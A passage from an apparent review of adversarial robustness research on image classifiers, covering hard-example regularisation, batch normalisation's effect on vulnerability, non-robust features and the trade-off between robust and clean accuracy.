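If memorising hard examples reduces robustness, removing them from the training set should improve it. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

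Further experiments suggest why the two measures moved in opposite directions. A network that had trained on the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them, while one that had not seen them had 0%. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
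|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training, but training on them for robustness gave lower robust accuracy than guessing among the ten classes would. When Lee and colleagues randomised the labels of the 5,000 hardest images, robust test accuracy hardly changed, in agreement with the test by Lee and Chung, but clean accuracy fell. The correct labels of hard images therefore help a model classify new images, as one would expect if many of the hard images are rare but genuine examples. However, an attacker can easily disrupt the features that the model learns from them.

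Removing hard images therefore discards useful information, and the best number to remove depends on the dataset and the radius. At 2/255, removing the hardest 10% slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 83.0% to 82.7%, which makes sense if almost every image is learnable at that radius.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the hard images but softening their labels. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class below 1 and divides the rest among the other classes, so training pushes the network less towards memorising the example. Their method smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

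| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.2% / 51.8% | 62.9% / 27.4% | 93.0% / 35.2% |
| Without the hardest 10% | 86.4% / 52.6% | 62.3% / 28.1% | 92.7% / 40.9% |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 87.0% / 52.0% | 63.0% / 27.7% | 92.7% / 38.4% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.1% / 54.0% | 63.0% / 29.3% | 92.9% / 42.0% |

Smoothing by difficulty gave the best robust accuracy on all three datasets and barely reduced clean accuracy. Equal smoothing used the same total amount but gave lower robust accuracy, so the gain came from concentrating the smoothing on the hard images. The robust figures come from a strong adaptive attack. The choice of attack matters most on SVHN, where smoothing by difficulty appeared to raise robust accuracy by 24 points, from 52.9% to 76.5%, under ordinary projected gradient descent, but raised it by only seven points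 under the stronger attack.

Adversarial distillation also softens labels, by training a network to match the predictions of an already robust teacher. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The first had a robust accuracy of 66.1% and made almost certain predictions on the unlearnable images. Its students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak and finished at 40.7%. The second teacher was less robust, at 57.7%, but its predictions on the unlearnable images were very uncertain. Its students lost only 0.5 points and finished at 50.6%. The teachers differed in other ways too, but across a wider set of teachers, uncertainty on these images was a good predictor of the students' robustness, unlike the teachers' own robustness.

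Hard examples may not fully explain the decline. Stutz (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that networks were more robust on test images when small changes to their weights barely altered their robust loss. Regularisers that encourage this flatness, including weight decay, also improved robustness. The two explanations may be compatible, because fitting thousands of unrelated exceptions could require finely adjusted weights. However, the correlation with flatness does not establish what causes the decline.

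### When fitting everything does no harm

Shi and colleagues proved that a network can also fit its whole training set under attack and remain robust on new data if the labels are reliable, the classes are well separated and the perturbation radius is small. If the true function is smooth enough, the network needs only slightly more parameters than there are training examples. Even these networks have a higher error under attack than without one. The proof constructs the networks, so it does not show that training would produce them.

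Zhang, Ding and colleagues studied training itself, for a simplified vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. In their data model, one patch contains a signal of length $\|\mu\|$ and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. All the labels are correct, so "benign overfitting" here means only that the network fits its training set almost perfectly under attack and still does well on new inputs. The signal-to-noise ratio is

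$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d} .$$

The outcome depends on this ratio, the number of training examples $n$, and the L2 radius $\tau$ within which the attacker can change each patch.

| Attack radius $\tau$ | Data needed | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| At most about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ | $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ above a constant | Attention learns to favour the signal |
| Larger, up to a constant fraction of $\|\mu\|$ | $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ above a constant divided by the target training loss | Attention stays almost uniform, and the network acts as a linear model |
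| At least $\|\mu\|$ | No amount is enough | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

Here $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer. In the first two cases, the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. What matters is how much of the signal survives the attack, compared with the noise in a single dimension. In experiments on artificial data with up to 22 training examples, the change from low to high test accuracy followed the predicted combination $n\,\text{SNR}^2$. Zhang, Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the images.

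The theorem also requires each patch to have more than about $n^2$ dimensions, which ensures that the noise in different examples hardly overlaps. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this would be about 2.5 billion dimensions per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

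## Do adversarial vulnerability and overfitting share a cause?

Suppose that adversarial vulnerability and overfitting do have a common cause in decision boundaries that lie too close to the data. Four predictions follow:

- Regularisers that reduce overfitting also make a classifier harder to attack.
- Vulnerability rises and falls with the gap between training error and test error.
- Adversarial perturbations exploit accidents of the training sample, so they contain nothing that helps to classify new images.
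- Training that makes a classifier more robust also makes it more accurate on unmodified images.

### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that general-purpose regularisers such as dropout, pretraining and averaging several models do little to reduce vulnerability. To test averaging, they combined the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST, which differed only in random choices such as their starting weights. If each network had overfitted in its own way, combining them should have cancelled most of the resulting errors. But with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the combination misclassified 91.1% of images perturbed to fool all twelve networks, and 87.9% of images perturbed to fool just one.

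They also argued that overfitting cannot easily explain why different models make the same mistakes. When a deep maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Two models trained on the same images could overfit to the same chance patterns, but Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial examples that fooled networks trained on different images.

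Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that weight decay helps a great deal against adversarial attacks. They enlarged MNIST images to 56 or 84 pixels wide, trained networks with two hidden layers, and attacked them with 100 small gradient-sign steps. Tanay, who had proposed the tilting account with Griffin, was a co-author.

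| Image width | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| 56 | No | Yes | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| 56 | Yes | No | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | No | No | 98.3% | 47.6% |
| 84 | No | Yes | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| 84 | Yes | No | 98.3% | 6.1% |
| 84 | Yes | Yes | 93.3% | 65.1% |

Weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 to 59 points. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would grow with image size in networks without strong regularisation, and weight decay stopped this growth. But it also lowered clean accuracy in every case, so these networks resemble Tanay and Griffin's strongly regularised classifiers, which became more robust but less accurate.

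Galloway and colleagues disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues partly because they used different attack radii. Galloway and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 on images scaled to unit variance, which is about 0.03 when pixels run from 0 to 1. If weight decay moves the decision boundary from 0.02 to 0.04 away from an image, it defeats an attack with a radius of 0.03 but makes no difference to one with a radius of 0.25.

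Batch normalisation is harder to reconcile with a common cause. It often improves clean accuracy, and its inventors suggested that it reduces the need for other regularisation. The next table compares networks without and with it under projected gradient descent attacks. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, without / with | Accuracy under attack, without / with |
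|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |

In the VGG network on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 1.1 points, so it reduced overfitting while increasing vulnerability. Galloway and colleagues did not intend their attacks as a formal security evaluation, but two checks suggest that the increase in vulnerability is real. Doubling the number of attack steps on a 16-layer network lowered its accuracy only from 28.9% to 28.5%. When perturbations computed on ImageNet networks with batch normalisation were applied to networks without it, and vice versa, the networks without it resisted them better.

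Batch normalisation may add a vulnerability separate from any caused by overfitting. If so, a regulariser's effect on test error is a poor guide to its effect on robustness.

### VAT networks under multi-step attacks

VAT should be a favourable case for the first prediction because it penalises sensitivity directly. Miyato and colleagues found that it made MNIST networks more resistant to virtual adversarial perturbations. But they had trained the networks on the same kind of perturbation, and networks trained against a single-step attack can become resistant only to that attack.

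An experiment by Uesato and colleagues provides better evidence. They replaced VAT's search with a multi-step attack and kept the loss the same. Robust accuracy rose, so VAT's own search had evidently left some damaging directions unpenalised.

The radius also limits what VAT can protect against. On MNIST, VAT gave the lowest test error with an L2 radius of 2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.07 gives a perturbation of about that length, whereas changing them all by 0.25 gives a length of 7. A network whose prediction never changed within VAT's radius could still fail under the L-infinity attacks that researchers normally use on MNIST. Low test error after VAT is therefore not evidence of robustness to these larger perturbations.

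### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) varied overfitting by changing only the amount of training data, which ranged from 250 to 40,000 images. They trained five networks at each training-set size and attacked them in two ways.

The regular attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3, while the on-manifold attack could produce only realistic images. In one dataset, a program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, rotated, sheared and scaled them, so the researchers knew the data manifold exactly. The on-manifold attack followed the gradient with respect to the program's settings, such as the angle of rotation, and always produced a genuine letter of the same class. A generative network trained separately on each class replaced the program for handwritten characters (EMNIST)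 and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

Networks with lower test error were more robust to the on-manifold attack, but their robustness to the regular attack hardly changed with test error. The regular perturbations left the manifold almost at a right angle. For the drawn letters, the genuine image closest to an adversarial example was nearly always the one the attack had started from.

The on-manifold result is nearly true by definition. A rotated letter that fools the network could have appeared in the test set, so the attack has found an ordinary test error. The result for regular attacks is more informative, although a success rate can hide differences if the attack nearly always succeeds. Stutz and colleagues therefore also measured the average perturbation size on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, and reached the same conclusion.

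This counts against the prediction that vulnerability tracks the generalisation gap, at least when the amount of data changes the gap. It is compatible with boundary tilting, since a boundary can tilt a long way along directions of low variance while changing few labels. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, however, vulnerability and overfitting rose together only when regularisation was weaker than its best level. Adding data to a network with fixed regularisation need not remove the tilt.

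Comparisons between different networks even point in the opposite direction. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that the more accurate ones are easier to attack. It fits the average L-infinity distance to an adversarial example with the formula

$$(4.3\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 8.5)\times 10^{-2}.$$

By this formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the distance from 0.046 to 0.016. Stutz and colleagues object that these classifiers differ in architecture and training as well as in accuracy. Batch normalisation could be one such difference, since it raises both accuracy and vulnerability.

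The on-manifold attack also makes a good regulariser. Training on its perturbations lowered the test error on the drawn letters considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative network imitated the images less well. Training on the most damaging combinations of shift, rotation, shear and scale restored the benefit on both datasets, and worked better than training on random combinations. A worst-case search can therefore lower test error more than random augmentation if it is restricted to realistic images.

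### Using adversarial examples to detect overfitting

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, used realistic perturbations to check whether models had overfitted the test set. This may have happened because researchers have selected models by their scores on the same test images for years. Collecting a new test set instead is difficult, because the new images may differ from the old ones in other ways.

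Their method tries shifting each correctly classified image by up to five pixels in each direction and picks the shift that causes the most confident mistake. This raises the error rate, so the method weights each mistake to compensate. For example, if the attack would move three neighbouring images onto a misclassified image, that image gets a weight of 1/4, because it and its three neighbours, all equally likely, now lead to the same mistake. The weighted error equals the ordinary error on average if the model is independent of the images, but if the model has overfitted them, the ordinary error is too low and the two should differ.

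On the 1.27 million ImageNet training images, the method detected with 99.9994% confidence that a VGG16 network depended on them. Random shifts did not detect this. On the test images, the method found no sign of overfitting in VGG16 or in 120 separately trained copies of ResNet-50. It may have been too weak to detect any, since it also found nothing in samples of training images about as large as the test set.

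Overfitting therefore leaves some mistakes very close to the training images, as would be expected if overfitting and adversarial vulnerability shared a cause. But the effect is weak, appearing only in the average over a very large sample, whereas an ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every image.

### Features that are useful but easily disrupted

The third prediction, that adversarial perturbations contain nothing useful for new images, had its most direct test from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any number computed from an image a feature. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label $y$, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation, so that

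$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary trained network. For each training image, they picked a target class, added a small perturbation that changed the network's prediction to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but was now labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

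In one version, they gave each image a random target. In the other, they chose the target based on the original class, so that every dog became a "cat" and every cat became, say, a "bird". The table gives the test accuracy for CIFAR-10 and for a subset of ImageNet with classes merged into a few broad groups.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
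| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content could account for a little of the accuracy, because the perturbation may slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. It cannot explain the accuracy in the last row, where the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would call every dog a "cat" at test time. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class.

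In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the normal test set. Vulnerability therefore depends on the patterns in the data as well as on how training fits them. The patterns that networks have in common also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Among five architectures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled images.

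The experiment disproves the claim that all adversarial perturbations are accidents of the training sample, but some may still be. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and cannot teach a new network to classify normal images. Such accidents also occur in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. When a classifier in that model is trained on few examples, an attacker mostly exploits random errors in its weights, which would be different for another sample.

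### Brittle features as a tilted boundary

Ilyas and colleagues also used a model to relate non-robust features to boundary tilting. In this model, the two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance.

If two features have means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.0025, their weights are 1 and 40. The second feature's large weight is justified because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. But an attacker can reverse the sign of that mean by shifting the feature by only 0.2.

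For L2 attacks with a small enough radius, Ilyas and colleagues proved (in a slightly relaxed version of the problem) that adversarial training acts as if each variance $v$ were

$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac1\lambda + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda}+\frac{v^2}{4}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ becomes smaller as the radius grows. The added amount matters most for features with a low variance. The table shows the effect for $\lambda = 10$, with the tilt measured from the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier.

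| Training | Weights | Tilt | Clean accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 40 | 83° | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.84 and 0.85 | 40° | 86.4% | 0.77 |

The ordinary boundary tilts steeply along a low-variance direction and passes close to the data, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. But the classifier has not overfitted, because it is derived from the exact distribution and the tilt reduces its error. Tanay and Griffin allow for this case, since they attribute tilt to overfitting only when it exceeds that of the most accurate linear classifier. A boundary can therefore lie close to the data either because the classifier has overfitted or because the tilt makes it more accurate, and correcting the boundary lowers test error only in the first case.

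The evidence for boundary tilting in deep networks does not separate the two. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It estimates each adversarial example's distance from the data manifold by passing the example through a generative network and measuring how much the image changes. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold, and training against a stronger attack brought them closer still.

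We would expect this if adversarial training removed a tilt, but the direct check of the boundary used only two clusters of points in the plane. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues would also produce this result. The CIFAR-10 networks also lost clean accuracy as the training attack became stronger, which suggests that at least some of what training removed was useful.

The 2026 study of hard examples by Lee, Lee and colleagues also supports the view that networks learn useful but brittle features, because the hardest CIFAR-10 images were valuable for ordinary training but almost no use for adversarial training.

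### When robustness costs accuracy

If adversarial training takes away useful features, it should lower clean accuracy, contrary to the fourth prediction. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

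With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift every mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

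No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Consider an input whose strong feature is $+1$ and whose weak features are typical of the label $-1$. On unmodified data, its label is almost certainly $-1$. Under attack, it is usually an altered input with the label $+1$. Whichever answer the classifier gives, it will be wrong in one of these situations. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

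$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. More data does not raise this limit, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution.

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack in this example changes the most probable label, so its results are not true adversarial examples. An invisible change to a photograph of a dog, by contrast, does not make it a photograph of a cat. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites a similar view from Yang and colleagues, that the trade-off may come from current training methods rather than being inherent. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier may exist for photographs, but answer that today's networks may still get part of their accuracy from brittle features and lose that part when robust training rules those features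 out.

### Too little data for a robust function

Adversarial training can also hurt when the best classifier is robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, start from these results for CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
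| Robust, training images | – | 100% |
| Robust, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced vulnerability, and the gap between clean training and test accuracy grew from 4.8 to 12.7 points. The network was therefore less vulnerable and more overfitted at the same time. It had enough capacity to fit every training image robustly, so a lack of capacity does not explain the loss of accuracy. (With the different radius and network that Sanyal and colleagues used, adversarial training lowered training and test accuracy equally, so the loss there came from underfitting.)

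A regression problem shows how this can happen. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the target is the number itself plus noise. A few inputs lie slightly above or below a whole number, and their target is the nearest whole number. The true function is therefore a staircase, and small shifts in the input don't change its output. Ordinary training on a few points finds something close to a straight line, which is right at all the whole numbers, including those missing from the sample. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around each training point, so it must learn a staircase, which is more complicated than a line. It does this badly with 40 examples, but with 25,000 it does it well and has a lower error than ordinary training.

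When the true function was flat everywhere, the robust function was also the simplest one, and adversarial training helped at every sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered test error, especially with few training examples. So the effect of robustness on accuracy depends on whether it makes the function simpler or more complicated.

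With very little data, adversarial training can even reduce the robustness it is meant to improve. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports experiments on sets of 20 or 50 images, including bird photographs that the attacker could blur or relight. Training against larger perturbations raised the error under attack. With more images, adversarial training produced more robust models than ordinary training.

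### Does more data close the gap?

Studies disagree about how the size of the training set changes adversarial training's effect on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, and hurt when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that its disadvantage on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST they saw no drop in accuracy with large training sets, and they attribute the difference from Tsipras and colleagues' result to a better choice of starting weights.

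The strength of the attack can determine which of these happens. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied two Gaussian classes with a loss that falls linearly as the score margin grows. More data improved clean performance when the attacker was weak. With a medium-strength attacker, performance improved, worsened and then improved again as data was added. With a strong attacker, more data made performance worse almost from the start.

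An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature has a true mean of 0.2 for the positive class and −0.2 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1, and its weight must lie between −1 and 1. With the linear loss, adversarial training gives the feature zero weight if the absolute value of its average, after multiplying by the labels, is below $\epsilon$. Otherwise it gives the feature full weight. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and ten examples, the average is above 0.3 by chance 38% of the time and below −0.3 only 6% of the time, so the classifier often uses the feature correctly. With 1,000 examples, the average exceeds 0.3 only 0.1% of the time, so the classifier almost always gives a useful feature zero weight. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, more data would make the classifier keep the feature instead.

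More data should therefore help only if the useful features can survive the attack. CIFAR-10 seems to have some useful features that can and some that cannot. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, adding pseudo-labelled images narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between TRADES and ordinary training from about ten points to about seven.

### Lower confidence after adversarial training

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, examined how adversarial training affects a network's confidence. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet against L-infinity attacks of increasing strength. As the attacks grew stronger, the gap between training loss and test loss shrank, as expected of a regulariser, but the test error rose.

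On the two CIFAR datasets, the average test loss fell even though the networks made more mistakes. This is possible because the loss depends on confidence. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9 on that example, while two mistakes that each give the correct class a probability of 40% have a combined loss of 1.8. The score margins of the test images had moved towards zero, and the networks now misclassified, by a small margin, some images that they had narrowly classified correctly before.

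Adversarial training can reduce the model's confidence in an example, measured by the score margin, while pushing the boundary further from it in the input space. This is possible because the distance to the boundary is roughly the score margin divided by the slope. If training reduces the margin from 2 to 1 and the slope from 20 to 2, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

Wen and colleagues traced the lower confidence to the network's layers. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and stronger adversarial training made the stretching more equal. They conjecture that the network cannot distinguish changes caused by an attack from real differences between classes, so it dampens both. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error grew even though the gap in loss narrowed, so whether adversarial training reduces overfitting can depend on which gap one measures.

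### Why VAT can still lower test error

These experiments help explain VAT's gains. VAT helped most when labels were scarce, which is also when Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped. They cite VAT as an example of the view that worst-case perturbations are a powerful form of data augmentation. VAT's unlabelled examples also provide more points at which to learn a smooth function. In the staircase problem, adding 1,000 unlabelled points with pseudo-labels removed most of the disadvantage of robust training.

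How the radius is chosen also affects clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues chose VAT's radius to minimise error on clean validation images, so they would have rejected a radius that removed too many useful features in favour of a smaller one. Someone defending a classifier has to use a radius that covers the expected attack, even if accuracy falls. AdvProp's accuracy gains on ImageNet also came from radii chosen for clean accuracy.

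VAT is also gentler than standard adversarial training. Wen and colleagues contrast its soft penalty with standard training's hard requirement that the network classify every perturbed image correctly. VAT also searches for perturbations less exactly than a multi-step attack does. This may help, since a more exact search lowered accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' radio-signal experiments.

A soft penalty can still reduce accuracy if it is strong enough. TRADES uses almost the same penalty as VAT, but with a stronger attack and a radius chosen for defence. Raising the penalty's weight made networks more robust but less accurate on clean inputs.
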